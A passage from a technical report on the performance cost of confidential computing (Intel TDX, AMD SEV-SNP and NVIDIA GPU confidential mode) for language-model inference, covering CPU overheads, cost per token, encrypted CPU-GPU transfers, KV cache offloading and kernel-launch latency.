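AMX also reduced TDX's overhead, by up to 2% for throughput and up to 30% for delay. This is surprising because faster arithmetic should make the cores spend a larger share of their time waiting for memory. The team attributes the reduction to AMX lowering the traffic between sockets in the delay tests. The baseline may also contribute, because the study compares all these runs with a VM that uses AMX. The overhead of a TDX run without AMX may therefore include some of the speed lost by turning AMX off.

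Turning AMX off with int8 weights produced an overhead of up to 96% for throughput and 1,700% for delay. This happened because IPEX had no int8 code for the processor's older vector instructions, so these figures don't measure the effect of encryption.

The team also tested retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. They ran an Elasticsearch database and three ways of ranking documents inside TDX, one using only keywords and two using small language models. TDX slowed them by 6–7%. The test used BEIR, a benchmark for document search, so the figure covers finding the documents but not writing an answer from them. The overhead was similar to that of text generation, even though search uses a processor differently.

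### Other measurements of TDX

Two companies that sell servers or cloud services have published overheads that are smaller than the ETH team's or near the middle of its range. For a white paper on its PowerEdge servers, Dell ran Llama 2 7B on another fifth-generation Xeon, one request at a time, and compared TDX with an ordinary VM. TDX added 1.7–2.9% to the delay per token for inputs of 128 and 2,048 tokens. With bfloat16 weights and the shorter input, the delay rose from 34.97 to 35.9 milliseconds.

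Google Cloud's *We tested Intel’s AMX CPU accelerator for AI. Here’s what we learned* (2024) covers Sapphire Rapids, the previous Xeon generation. It reports speedups over an older type of VM, so the overhead of TDX has to be calculated from them. Throughput for Llama 2 7B was 7.7 times that of the older VM without TDX and 7.3 times with it, an overhead of about 5%. The overhead was the same for the 13B model. Google used its largest machine of this type, which has four NUMA nodes, so TDX VMs with several nodes do not always have the heavy losses that the ETH team found.

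Dong, Feng and Wang (2025) found in *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* that TDX made small models faster. They used the same processor model as the smaller ETH server. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 generated 25.67 tokens per second under TDX, more than twice its speed in the unprotected baseline. A 14-billion-parameter version ran slower under TDX than in the baseline. Dong and colleagues suggest that the speedup came from TDX using a better configuration of the processor's instructions. But their baseline was a Docker container running directly on the host, rather than the same VM with TDX turned off. The speedup more likely came from a difference in how the two systems assigned threads to cores, since nothing in TDX speeds up arithmetic.

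Idle cores can add overhead that has little to do with memory. Misono and colleagues ran BERT-Large, an older language model that analyzes text but doesn't generate it, on VMs of several sizes. In the largest Intel VM, with 56 virtual CPUs, TDX reduced throughput by 18%, from 21.6 to 17.7 examples per second. They kept every test within one NUMA node, so bad memory placement can't be the reason.

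They traced much of the loss to threads going to sleep and waking up. When a thread finishes its share of a calculation, it waits for the others, and its core may go idle. The VM then hands control to the hypervisor (a VM exit). Under TDX, a trusted module manages each exit, and a simple call to the hypervisor took 12.1 microseconds instead of 1.8. The BERT test made about 99,000 such calls per second. The extra time, roughly 10 microseconds per call, added up to only about one core's time out of 56, but a thread that wakes up late can delay all the others.

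Idle polling, which makes idle cores keep checking for work instead of sleeping, reduced TDX's overhead on BERT to 4.3%. But the cores then always appear fully busy to the host, so it can't use them for other customers. Text generation also makes threads wait for each other at every layer, so idle polling is worth trying when a VM with many cores shows a large performance loss.

### AMD's SEV-SNP

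The ETH team did not test an AMD processor. They argue that the Intel results should roughly carry over because SEV-SNP works much like TDX and has had similar overheads in other benchmarks. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of text generation on an AMD CPU with SEV-SNP on and off.

BERT is the closest substitute. In Misono and colleagues' largest AMD VM, with 64 virtual CPUs, SEV-SNP reduced BERT's throughput by 16%, from 14.0 to 11.7 examples per second. Idle polling cut the loss to 2.3%. Both losses are slightly lower than TDX's on the Intel machine. This supports the ETH team's assumption, although BERT processes a whole text at once, so it resembles prefill more than decode. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth, and SEV-SNP's bandwidth loss was less than half of TDX's. AMD might therefore do somewhat better than the Intel results suggest.

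*Parma* (2023), which describes a system for running containers in confidential VMs, reports a worse result from an older test. NVIDIA's Triton inference server lost 26% of its throughput under SEV-SNP, and Parma's own security checks added only 1% to that. The paper also reports an average overhead of 13% on a standard set of processor benchmarks, with a range of 1% to 38% depending on the program.

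In a 2026 test, confidential VMs ran faster than ordinary ones. Foschine, Takazono and colleagues, in *A Reproducible Evaluation of Confidential Computing for AI Inference in Public Clouds*, ran a model that converts documents into lists of numbers for search. They used small Google Cloud VMs with four virtual CPUs. The SEV-SNP VM processed 11.5–13.1% more documents per second than the ordinary one, and a TDX VM processed 4.8–5.9% more than its own baseline. Foschine and colleagues don't attribute the higher speeds to the protection. The VMs may have been on different physical hosts with different neighbors, and the test had no repeated runs to show how much the results vary. Differences as large as those measured could easily hide a true overhead of several percent.

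Tests of newer AMD chips have mostly used software other than language models. *Generational Performance Leap for Azure Confidential Computing* (Rakeshginjupalli, 2025) summarizes a study of fourth-generation EPYC processors commissioned by Microsoft and AMD, in which SEV-SNP reduced performance by 8% on processor-heavy work and 2% on memory-heavy work. Phoronix's *Evaluating The Performance Cost To AMD SEV-SNP On EPYC 9005 VMs*, on the next generation, gives 2–10% as the typically reported range. For text generation on a well-configured AMD server, an overhead below 10% is only a reasonable guess.

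### Cost per token against a confidential H100

A GPU generates text much faster than a CPU but costs more to rent. The cost of a million tokens is

hourly price × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600).

The ETH team made this comparison for Llama 2 7B in bfloat16, with 128 input and 128 output tokens. They measured TDX on one socket of their larger server and confidential mode on a rented H100. For prices, they used Google Cloud's spot rates in one US region, which are discounted rates for machines that Google can take back at short notice. They assumed 128 gigabytes of memory and varied the number of CPU cores. With few cores, the fixed price of memory made up most of the cost, so adding cores made each token cheaper. Beyond about 32 cores, throughput leveled off and the cost per token rose again.

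When processing one request at a time, the confidential H100 cost about twice as much per token as the CPU. The gap shrank as the batch grew, and at 128 requests the two cost the same. Longer prompts made the GPU competitive at smaller batch sizes. With a batch of four, doubling the input length took the H100 from 86% more expensive than the CPU to 10% cheaper. The team attributes the effect of prompt length to attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, because its arithmetic grows with the square of the input length.

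These comparisons give the CPU and GPU the same batch size, which suits an operator with little traffic. An operator with enough users would fill the GPU with a large batch and pay much less per token. The CPU is therefore cheaper only for small models with few simultaneous users and short prompts. Confidential mode has little effect on this result, because it adds less than 10% overhead on either processor, while their costs differ by a factor of two.

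Cheaper CPUs can extend that advantage a little. The ETH team notes that the older Sapphire Rapids machines cost almost half as much to rent but were up to 40% slower. Even if they were 40% slower, each token would cost about a sixth less.

A small VM can also be much slower than the server in that study. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model generated 1.98 tokens per second on the CPU of a TDX VM with 32 gigabytes of memory, and 72.45 on a confidential H20, a Hopper GPU. The GPU would cost less per token unless its hourly price was more than 36.6 times the VM's. At about two tokens per second, the CPU would also be too slow for most conversations.

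### Newer processors and prices

No one seems to have repeated the comparison with a confidential H100 using 2026 processors and prices. *GCP C3 vs C4 benchmark*, published on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, tested TDX on Granite Rapids, the Xeon generation after Emerald Rapids. With TDX on in both, Google's Granite Rapids VM was 43–51% faster than its Sapphire Rapids VM on processor tests and 33% faster on a memory test. On Granite Rapids, the results with and without TDX were within 0.4% of each other. The small difference is encouraging, but the tests were short, general-purpose programs, and none streamed gigabytes of weights as a language model does.

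*The Xeon Exit Is a Batch Lane, Not a Serving Lane* describes a test on Granite Rapids in the summer of 2026, without confidential mode. Its author, whose consulting practice has Intel as a client, ran a customized version of Google's Gemma 4 26B in 22 configurations. The target was a first token within five seconds and at least 15 tokens per second for each user. No configuration met both requirements. The program llama.cpp generated more than 20 tokens per second but took 36 seconds to start answering a 6,000-token prompt. vLLM started in about six seconds but generated text at about half the speed.

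Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning each token uses only some of the specialized parts, called experts, in its layers. Software was again part of the problem, because neither program ran the experts on AMX and much of the arithmetic fell back to slower vector instructions. At full load, computing cost $10–14 per million tokens, which the author considers acceptable for overnight jobs on a private model. The price comparison doesn't matter much to someone who can't get a confidential GPU. The author had turned to CPUs because Google denied a request for GPUs within seconds but approved more CPU capacity in four to six minutes.

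Better software could make CPUs more competitive with GPUs, particularly for long prompts. AMD (2026) reports that its ZenDNN library makes llama.cpp process prompts up to 4.5 times faster on EPYC processors. This would help most with prefill, where CPUs are weakest against GPUs, and less with decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth. AMD's announcement does not cover SEV-SNP.

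## Encrypted transfers between CPU and GPU memory

Confidential mode barely slows work that stays inside the GPU. On a B300, Yin and Wang multiplied 8,192 × 8,192 matrices at 1,574 trillion operations per second in normal mode and 1,570 trillion in confidential mode, or 99.8% of normal speed. They also ran a chain of 96,000 multiplications, which took only 0.1% longer in confidential mode. The chain used 6.4 gigabytes of weights, far more than the GPU's caches can hold, so the GPU had to keep fetching weights from its main memory. Encrypting that memory would probably have caused a larger slowdown.

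A separate test of the B300's memory speed did show a drop, from 3,156 to 2,879 gigabytes per second (GB/s), or 0.912 of normal. Yin and Wang don't explain the drop, which by their standard is too small to interpret from a single run. On an H200, they found memory speed close to normal. Confidential mode also uses a little GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver reserves 700 megabytes on a B200, which has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, and that the amount does not grow with the workload.

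Copies between the CPU and GPU are much slower in confidential mode. The same B300 received data from the CPU at 55.5 GB/s in normal mode and 11.3 GB/s in confidential mode. The slowdown matters when a server has to move gigabytes, for example to load weights or bring back a stored KV cache. It hardly affects a model that is already loaded, because that model exchanges only a few kilobytes per token with the CPU.

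### One copy through the bounce buffer

A program starts a copy by calling a CUDA function such as cudaMemcpyAsync. In normal mode, the GPU can then read the data straight from CPU memory by direct memory access (DMA), and the CPU does almost nothing. In confidential mode, the CPU has to encrypt the data first. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) traced this process on an H100. The CUDA library passes the data to OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which writes the ciphertext directly into the bounce buffer. A copy engine on the GPU then fetches and decrypts it.

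Copies from the GPU take the same route in reverse, and the CPU decrypts them. The library splits large copies into pieces. When Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 gibibytes (GiB) from a B200, they recorded 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 kilobytes each, which matches the size of the bounce buffer.

AES-GCM uses an initialization vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key. The CPU and GPU take the IV from matching counters, which also block replayed messages, and each adds one to its counter after every transfer. The GPU can decrypt a ciphertext only if it arrives in the position that matches its IV, so encrypting data early requires knowing how many other transfers will come first.

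The encryption takes place inside the CUDA call, so the program has to wait for it. When Tan and colleagues copied 32 megabytes to the GPU, the call returned after 1.4 microseconds in normal mode, because the CPU only had to queue the copy, and after 5,252 microseconds in confidential mode. Programs designed to do other work during a copy lose that time, which can greatly slow text generation.

### Bandwidth and transfer size

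Yin and Wang measured sustained transfers on both GPU generations:

| GPU and direction | Normal (GB/s) | Confidential (GB/s) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, CPU to GPU | 55.5 | 11.3 | 20% |
| B300, GPU to CPU | 57.4 | 12.1 | 21% |
| H200, CPU to GPU | 55.3 | 10.0 | 18% |
| H200, GPU to CPU | 55.1 | 10.4 | 19% |

The RTX Pro 6000 reached 11.5–11.7 GB/s in confidential mode. Three quite different GPUs had nearly the same transfer speed, which suggests that the path between the CPU and GPU limits it.

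Tests on the H100 gave lower figures. Tan and colleagues measured 5.8 GB/s. Yang and colleagues measured an encryption rate of 3.36 GB/s and found that some copies took 19.7 times as long as in normal mode. Older encryption software may partly explain the lower figures. NVIDIA recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later because it uses AVX-512, a set of CPU instructions that process more data at once. Tan and colleagues used Ubuntu 20.04, whose standard version of OpenSSL is several years older.

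The test program also affects the result. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s for a B200 in one part of their paper and 3.5 GB/s in another, without explaining the difference. Yin and Wang's RTX Pro 6000 reached only 5 GB/s in a second test. Bandwidth measured with one program is therefore a rough guide to the bandwidth another will reach.

Small copies are much less efficient than large ones. Asad and Grunseid measured throughput on a B200 for copies of different sizes. Dividing each size by its throughput gives the approximate time per copy:

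| Size of copy | Throughput (GB/s) | Time per copy (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 | 31 |
| 64 KB | 1.86 | 35 |
| 256 KB | 4.93 | 53 |
| 1 MB | 7.21 | 140 |
| 16 MB | 9.41 | 1,800 |
| 64 MB | 9.64 | 7,000 |

These results roughly fit a simple formula:

time per copy ≈ 30 microseconds + size / 10 GB/s

Copying 4 kilobytes takes almost as long as copying 64 kilobytes because most of the time is a fixed 30 microseconds per copy. A program needs about 140 microseconds to send a megabyte in one piece, but about 8 milliseconds to send it in 256 pieces of 4 kilobytes. Combining small copies is therefore one of the simplest ways to reduce the overhead.

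### The fixed cost of a small copy

Published estimates of this fixed overhead differ by a factor of more than 50. Asad and Grunseid put it at 3–6 microseconds, while Yin and Wang put it at about 330 microseconds. Much of the gap exists because the two pairs of researchers measured different things.

Asad and Grunseid's figure covers only the time spent in the encryption library. Their bandwidth results imply that a whole small copy takes about 30 microseconds, so the cipher accounts for a small part of it. Others have measured roughly similar times directly. Tan and colleagues found that a call to copy 32 bytes to an H100 took 15 microseconds, compared with 1.4 in normal mode. Yin and Wang measured 40 microseconds for a 32-byte copy from the GPU, compared with 17 in normal mode.

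The 330 microseconds can't be the minimum for every copy, because a 256-kilobyte copy on the B200 took about 53 microseconds in total. Yin and Wang inferred their figure from timings inside the VM and a profile of vLLM, and they acknowledge that they did not trace the driver or the copy engine. The figure probably includes some waiting, since a copy on a busy server may wait for earlier ones to finish. About 30 microseconds is a better estimate for an isolated small copy, but a server that makes many copies at once can lose far more time on each.

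### Threads, streams and contexts

Programmers normally speed up transfers by running several at once, either from multiple CPU threads or in multiple CUDA streams, which are separate queues of GPU work. Neither method helps in confidential mode if all the transfers belong to one CUDA context, the working environment a program sets up on a GPU.

Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to a B200 at 10.2 GB/s with either one thread or four, but only 5.4 GB/s with 16. On the RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang found that bandwidth stayed at 4.9–5.0 GB/s however many streams they used. For 32-byte copies, going from one stream to 16 cut the average time per copy from 17 to 13 microseconds in normal mode, but only from 40 to 39 in confidential mode.

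Adding contexts increased total bandwidth. On the RTX Pro 6000, total bandwidth to the GPU rose from about 5 GB/s with one context to about 35 GB/s with 24. On the B300, several processes running at once, each with its own context, reached 34.2 GB/s to the GPU and 40.0 GB/s from it, or 62% and 70% of normal speed.

Contexts are slow to create, though. Yin and Wang needed 5.2 seconds to create eight, so a server would have to create them in advance and keep them. The first public version of confidential mode on Hopper also allowed at most 18 contexts at once, according to NVIDIA's release notes. Most serving programs use one context per GPU, and spreading their memory copies over several requires changes to the software.

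### What limits the bandwidth

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to encryption on the CPU. They found that each GPU's secure session uses only one CPU core at a time. A core on their server could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, and copies ran at about 10 GB/s. For 64-megabyte copies, encryption kept that core busy 77% of the time.

Yin and Wang argue that all the copies in a context have to share a small set of secure copy channels, the GPU's encrypted routes for data. This shortage would explain why extra streams make no difference. NVIDIA's documentation supports part of this argument, since it attributes the limit on contexts to the number of secure channels the copy engines can handle.

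To test the role of encryption, Yin and Wang turned off AES-NI and PCLMUL, the CPU's basic instructions for AES-GCM encryption, and combined bandwidth in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s. This confirms that the CPU has to encrypt the data before it can move. When they turned off only the newer versions of these instructions, which process several blocks at once, bandwidth fell by just 3.4%. They conclude that encryption speed is not the bottleneck.

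That conclusion may hold only for several contexts together. One context on the B300 moved 11–12 GB/s each way, so the combined 40.4 GB/s almost certainly came from more than one context. The test provides little evidence about what limits a single context, which is what Asad and Grunseid measured.

Results from the H100 suggest that encryption is the main limit on its transfer speed. Tan and colleagues split the encryption among several CPU threads and did it before the program needed the data. They found that copies could then reach about 40 GB/s, up from roughly 6 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid's figures lead to a similar estimate for the B200. If encryption takes 77% of the time for a large copy at 9.6 GB/s, removing it would raise the speed to about 42 GB/s.

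Both explanations can therefore be right. One core's encryption speed probably limits a single context to around 10 GB/s. Adding contexts brings in more cores, but something else, perhaps the secure channels, then limits the total to about 40 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid conclude that encryption can scale only by adding GPUs, but they tested extra threads within one context, not extra contexts.

The sources also disagree about which bounce buffer the GPU uses. Linux provides one, SWIOTLB, for devices that cannot reach a program's memory directly. Verma and Drean give it as an example of the buffer that GPU data passes through. Asad and Grunseid monitored SWIOTLB during their tests and saw it handle disk and network traffic but never GPU traffic. They conclude that NVIDIA's driver manages separate buffers. Their evidence is stronger, so administrators should not expect faster GPU copies from enlarging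 SWIOTLB.

### Why pinned memory becomes the slow path

An operating system can normally move a program's data around in physical memory or out to disk. Memory that it may move is called pageable. A GPU cannot safely read pageable memory by DMA because the data might move during the copy, so the driver first copies it to a fixed location. Programmers avoid this extra step by asking for pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in place. Verma and Drean measured both kinds on a B300:

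| Memory on the CPU side | Normal (GB/s) | Confidential (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Pageable | 19.2 | 15.0 |

In normal mode, transfers using pinned memory are nearly three times as fast as those using pageable memory, but in confidential mode they are slower. Pinned memory also slowed down on Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, where it kept about 18% of its normal speed in confidential mode.

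Pinning loses its advantage because data has to go through the bounce buffer whether or not the memory is pinned. This explains why pinned memory is no longer faster than unpinned memory, but not why it is slower. Verma and Drean's best guess is that NVIDIA has not optimized the pinned path for confidential mode.

NVIDIA's documentation and forum suggest that programs requesting pinned memory may get slower transfers because a different driver handles the copies. The Hopper release notes say that CUDA functions that use pinned memory are unsupported, but that Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) lets applications run anyway. UVM gives the CPU and GPU a shared set of addresses and moves data between them as needed. According to a reply in *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the UVM driver handles copies from memory that a program requested as pinned,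 and the ordinary CUDA driver handles other copies.

Gu and colleagues found that in confidential mode, the UVM driver must encrypt its instructions for a copy engine and pass them to an intermediate channel, which decrypts them and starts the work on another channel. UVM also often moves data only after a page fault, when the GPU has tried to use the data and failed. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) identifies this reliance on faults as a source of significant overhead. In the worst case that Yang and colleagues measured on an H100, a GPU function using UVM took 164,000 times as long in confidential mode. Explicit copies from pinned memory avoid at least some of these faults, but nobody has published a trace showing how much of the slowdown in pinned copies comes from UVM.

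Pinned memory may not be faster than pageable memory when confidential mode is on, so both are worth testing. NVIDIA's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, already replaces some pinned memory with pageable memory in that mode.

### Moving a stored KV cache

A server can save the KV cache after answering a message and reuse it when the user sends the next message. If GPU memory is full, the server can move the cache to CPU memory and copy it back later, a technique called KV cache offloading. Offloading avoids processing the earlier text again but requires a large transfer.

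Even with confidential computing off, copying a stored cache to the GPU can take longer than processing the new tokens. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of a 32-token question about a 65,000-token document, with Llama-3.1-405B. Copying the document's 33-gigabyte cache over PCIe takes about 500 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for the question takes about 13 milliseconds on an H100. At the 10 GB/s that Yin and Wang measured on a confidential H200, the same copy over one link would take 3.3 seconds.

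Yin and Wang measured the effect of offloading on a B300 with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model. Each request required the server to restore 1.1 GiB of cache, or about 1.18 gigabytes. At the measured bandwidths, the copy should take:

- normal mode: 1.18 / 55.5 = 21 milliseconds
- confidential mode: 1.18 / 11.3 = 105 milliseconds

Lower bandwidth should therefore add about 84 milliseconds to the time to first token. That time rose by 530 milliseconds, from 405 to 935, so lower bandwidth explains only about a sixth of the increase.

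The fixed overhead of each copy doesn't explain the rest either. In *Building py-kvcache* (2026), a study of offloading without confidential mode, vLLM's own offloading system made 21 transfers per request for a 40,000-token prompt. If the B300 test used a similar number, even an overhead of 330 microseconds per transfer would add only about 7 milliseconds per request.

Yin and Wang attribute the remaining delay to the large cache transfer competing for the secure channel with the small copies that vLLM makes at every step. When they turned off vLLM's overlapping of steps, the time to first token fell to 413 milliseconds with confidential mode still on, which supports their explanation. However, this is only 8 milliseconds above normal, while the slower link alone should add 84. Either the server did other useful work during most of the copy, or it moved less than 1.1 GiB for a typical request.

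Slower transfers also change when offloading is worthwhile. Llama 2 7B stores about half a megabyte of cache per token, so a B300 could restore about 106,000 tokens per second in normal mode and 21,000 in confidential mode. Recomputing a token takes about 14 billion operations, two for each weight. At half the speed that Yin and Wang measured for large matrices, the GPU could recompute about 56,000 tokens per second. By this rough estimate, restoring the cache is faster in normal mode and recomputing it is faster in confidential mode. The estimate leaves out the extra computation that attention needs on long texts, and recomputing uses GPU time that could go to other requests.

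Asad and Grunseid advise against any KV cache offloading in confidential mode, while Yin and Wang recommend being more selective about what to save. By default, vLLM copied far more data out of the GPU than it brought back. Yin and Wang changed a setting so that vLLM saved a cache block only after it had appeared at least twice. On the RTX Pro 6000 in confidential mode, this reduced the data copied out from 2.3 GiB to 2.3 megabytes and the time to first token from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

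This reuse-aware offloading works best when many requests share the same text, such as long instructions or a popular document. It helps less with a private conversation that the user resumes only once, because the server will not have saved the cache the first time and must recompute it.

### Encrypting predicted transfers in advance

PipeLLM, built by Tan and colleagues, keeps offloading but tries to avoid delays from encryption. It predicts which data the GPU will need next and encrypts it while the GPU is working on something else. Serving programs move data in regular patterns, which makes the predictions easier. For example, a program that keeps some of a model's layers in CPU memory loads them in the same order for every token, and vLLM usually restores the request it moved out most recently.

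PipeLLM also has to predict the IV that each transfer will use. Suppose the next IV is 5 and PipeLLM has encrypted a layer with IV 8, on the prediction that three small copies will come first. If the program requests the layer immediately, PipeLLM sends three one-byte dummy transfers to bring the counter to 8, then sends the layer. If the counter has already reached 9, PipeLLM has to encrypt the layer again. It therefore deliberately predicts slightly high. It also write-protects data that it has already encrypted, so any attempt to change the data triggers a fault, which signals that the ciphertext is out of date.

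Tan and colleagues tested PipeLLM on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. They used FlexGen, which can run models too large for the GPU by keeping some of the weights in CPU memory, and vLLM with a model that fit on the GPU but left little room for KV caches.

| Test | Loss in confidential mode | Loss with PipeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| FlexGen, OPT-66B and OPT-175B | 82.8–88.2% | under 19.6% |
| vLLM, OPT-30B | 33.3–52.8% | 5.2–14.2% |

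When Tan and colleagues made all of PipeLLM's predictions of the order wrong in one vLLM test, performance dropped by only 8.3%, mostly because of the dummy transfers. Using more CPU threads for encryption without prediction improved performance, but by less than PipeLLM did. PipeLLM with two threads outperformed ordinary confidential mode with four.

Some overhead remains because PipeLLM cannot raise the bandwidth above about 40 GB/s. It also does not speed up small copies, such as the tokens a server sends and receives at every step. Its dummy transfers show the host when a server is moving data in and out of the GPU, and may reveal how often predictions fail. Tan and colleagues say the security implications need more research. They describe their test machine as an ordinary KVM virtual machine and don't mention TDX, so their results may exclude the overhead of encrypting CPU memory.

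PipeLLM's large gains were also measured on servers that were short of GPU memory. OPT-66B needs about 132 gigabytes, which is too much for the H100 used in the tests but would fit on a B200. An operator who can keep the weights and active caches on the GPU avoids most of the transfer overhead. Yin and Wang add that extra overlap can hurt performance on Blackwell if it makes more copies compete for the same channel. Nobody has published results for PipeLLM on a Blackwell GPU.

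Reusing saved ciphertext when the GPU needs the same data again would be simpler, but it would let an attacker recognize repeated transfers or replay old ones. A safer long-term solution is TEE-IO, which would encrypt the PCIe link in hardware. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption in version 6.19, in February 2026. Tan and colleagues question whether the new hardware will be fast enough, since a standard H100 server has eight GPUs but only two CPUs to encrypt their traffic.

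## The added cost of launching work on the GPU

Once a model is on the GPU, a server moves little data over PCIe, but the CPU still has to send a command for each function the GPU runs. On Blackwell, each of these kernel launches takes several times as long in confidential mode, and a single decode step can need hundreds of them. According to NVIDIA, the delay in submitting work often affects inference more than the lower transfer bandwidth does.

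### How a launch reaches the GPU

In normal mode, the driver writes commands into a pushbuffer, a block of CPU memory that the GPU can also read. It adds the pushbuffer's address to a queue, then writes to a "doorbell" on the GPU to signal that new work is waiting. The GPU then fetches and runs the commands. Each time the driver launches a function, it also supplies the function's arguments and a small record of settings, such as the number of threads and the location of the function's code in GPU memory. The CPU doesn't wait for the function to finish, so it can queue the next launch within a few microseconds.

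This shared queue can't work in confidential mode, because the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory and the CPU cannot write to the GPU's protected memory. Gu and colleagues traced its replacement on an H100 in the UVM driver, whose source code is public. The driver's encrypted commands pass through a launch channel, which decrypts a short set of instructions into protected memory. Those instructions then decrypt the actual commands and start them on another channel, while a third channel prepares the launch channel for its next job. When the work finishes, the GPU encrypts a completion signal, which the driver must decrypt. An ordinary CUDA launch may follow a similar sequence, but its code is closed.

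Encrypting the command accounts for very little of the added time. A core on Asad and Grunseid's server can encrypt 13.9 GB per second, so a kilobyte takes about 0.07 microseconds. In their test of text generation with vLLM, the encryption library used 0.5% of CPU time. Verma and Drean also found that most of the extra time came from setup before the encryption, though they could not explain what the setup involved.

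### Time per launch

Three groups have measured launches with confidential mode on and off:

| GPU and source | What the test timed | Normal (microseconds) | Confidential (microseconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | One launch | 3.45 | 15.7 | 4.6 |
| B200, Asad and Grunseid | Waiting for the GPU, no launch | 1.62 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| B300, Verma and Drean | One launch in a long series | 7.4 | 26 | 3.5 |
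| B300, Verma and Drean | Launch, then wait for the result | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| Hopper, Verma and Drean | One launch in a long series | – | – | about 2.0 |
| Hopper, Verma and Drean | Launch, then wait for the result | – | – | about 2.6 |
| H100, Yang and colleagues | The launch call alone | – | – | 1.42 on average |

Both Blackwell studies report a figure of 3.5 times, but they calculate it differently. Verma and Drean divide the confidential time by the normal time. Asad and Grunseid divide the added time, about 12 microseconds, by the normal time, so their launches took 4.6 times as long in confidential mode. Launches in Verma and Drean's test were also slower in normal mode, which suggests the test program or the CPU contributed to the difference between the studies.

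Launches take longer still when a Blackwell VM has several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured "about 31 µs per launch" in an eight-GPU partition, but they don't make clear whether this is the total time or the added time. It is probably the total, because it is almost exactly twice the 15.7 microseconds for one GPU. Verma and Drean also found that the overhead doubled in Blackwell's multi-GPU mode. If so, confidential mode adds about 28 microseconds per launch, assuming the normal time stays at 3.45 microseconds.

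Asad and Grunseid conclude that the cost grows with the size of the partition, but they give figures only for one GPU and for eight. Verma and Drean found that the main jump came between one GPU and two, so the cause may be the multi-GPU mode itself. On Hopper, they found roughly the same overhead with one GPU as with several.

Yang and colleagues measured a lower ratio on the H100, partly because they timed only the launch call. The gap between launches also grew, by a factor of 1.43, and functions waited 2.32 times as long in the GPU's queue. Once started, functions that didn't use UVM took only 0.48% longer on average. The programs were mostly scientific and graph-processing benchmarks, and the launch ratio varied widely among them, reaching 5.31 in one that made only ten launches.

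The slowdown looks especially large in programs with few launches because the first launch of a function takes much longer than later ones. When Yang and colleagues launched one function 100 times and then a second function 100 times, the first launch of each was clearly slower than the rest. They also profiled a single launch and found about 52 nested function calls in confidential mode, compared with 37 in normal mode. The extra calls allocated a bounce buffer, converted private memory to shared memory and contacted the hypervisor through TDX. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the added launch time to these hypervisor calls.

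Slow hypervisor calls may explain the overhead of first launches better than that of a language model's repeated launches. Yang and colleagues cite an increase of more than 470% in the latency of these calls under TDX. But they are probably not the whole cause, because the launch overhead also depends on the GPU's generation and, on Blackwell, on whether the VM has more than one GPU.

### When the GPU has to wait

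Slower launches don't matter if the GPU always has other work queued. If each function runs for 50 microseconds, the CPU can launch the next one in time whether a launch takes 3.45 microseconds (normal mode) or 15.7 (confidential mode). If each function runs for only 5 microseconds, the CPU can still keep up in normal mode, but in confidential mode the GPU sits idle about two-thirds of the time.

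Yang and colleagues use the kernel-to-launch ratio, which is the time GPU functions (kernels) spend running divided by the time spent on launches and the gaps between them. Programs with a high ratio were barely slower in confidential mode. In two programs with a low ratio, one with 254 launches and the other with 1,611, launches determined the total running time.

Decode with a small batch tends to have a low ratio because it runs many short functions. Larger batches make each function run longer without adding many launches. Programmers can also combine several functions into one, a technique called kernel fusion. Yang and colleagues found that fusing everything into a single function was not the fastest option, because its one launch was very slow. This matters less for a server that launches the same functions millions of times, because the slow first launch of each function happens only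 once.

### Recording a step as a CUDA graph

A CUDA graph reduces the number of launches without changing the functions. The program usually records the graph once, while the server starts, and then replays it at every step. In eager mode, the program runs without graphs and the CPU launches each function separately.

Asad and Grunseid measured the benefit with a small program they wrote to imitate decode for a batch of eight. Each step runs 36 layers of five matrix multiplications, plus a final multiplication that scores the possible next tokens, for about 181 launches. The program then copies the chosen tokens back to the CPU. It uses no Python or serving software, so neither can affect the result.

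| Mode | Normal (microseconds per step) | Confidential (microseconds per step) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2,644 | 6,358 | 2.41 |
| Whole step in one graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 1.04 |

In normal mode, the graph saved 144 microseconds per step, because the GPU was already busy nearly all the time. In confidential mode, it saved 3,769 microseconds, or 59% of the step. The remaining 4% overhead is a best case, because the step was a fixed sequence that the program could record in one piece.

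### Estimating the added time from the number of launches

From these tests, Asad and Grunseid propose a simple rule for decode:

added time per step = number of launches × 12 microseconds

One test ran Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, in vLLM on one B200 with a batch of eight. Throughput was 1,772 tokens per second in normal mode and 1,179 in confidential mode. Each step produces eight tokens, so a step took 4.51 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode, a difference of 2.28 milliseconds. Dividing that difference by the added time per launch, roughly 12 microseconds, gives about 185 launches per step.

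Asad and Grunseid say that 185 is exactly the number of launches left after vLLM splits the step into several graphs, and that their test program "predicted the serving penalty to the submission". But they give no separate count of vLLM's launches. If they got 185 only by dividing the slowdown by the added time per launch, multiplying the two back together will always reproduce the slowdown, so the match can't confirm the rule.

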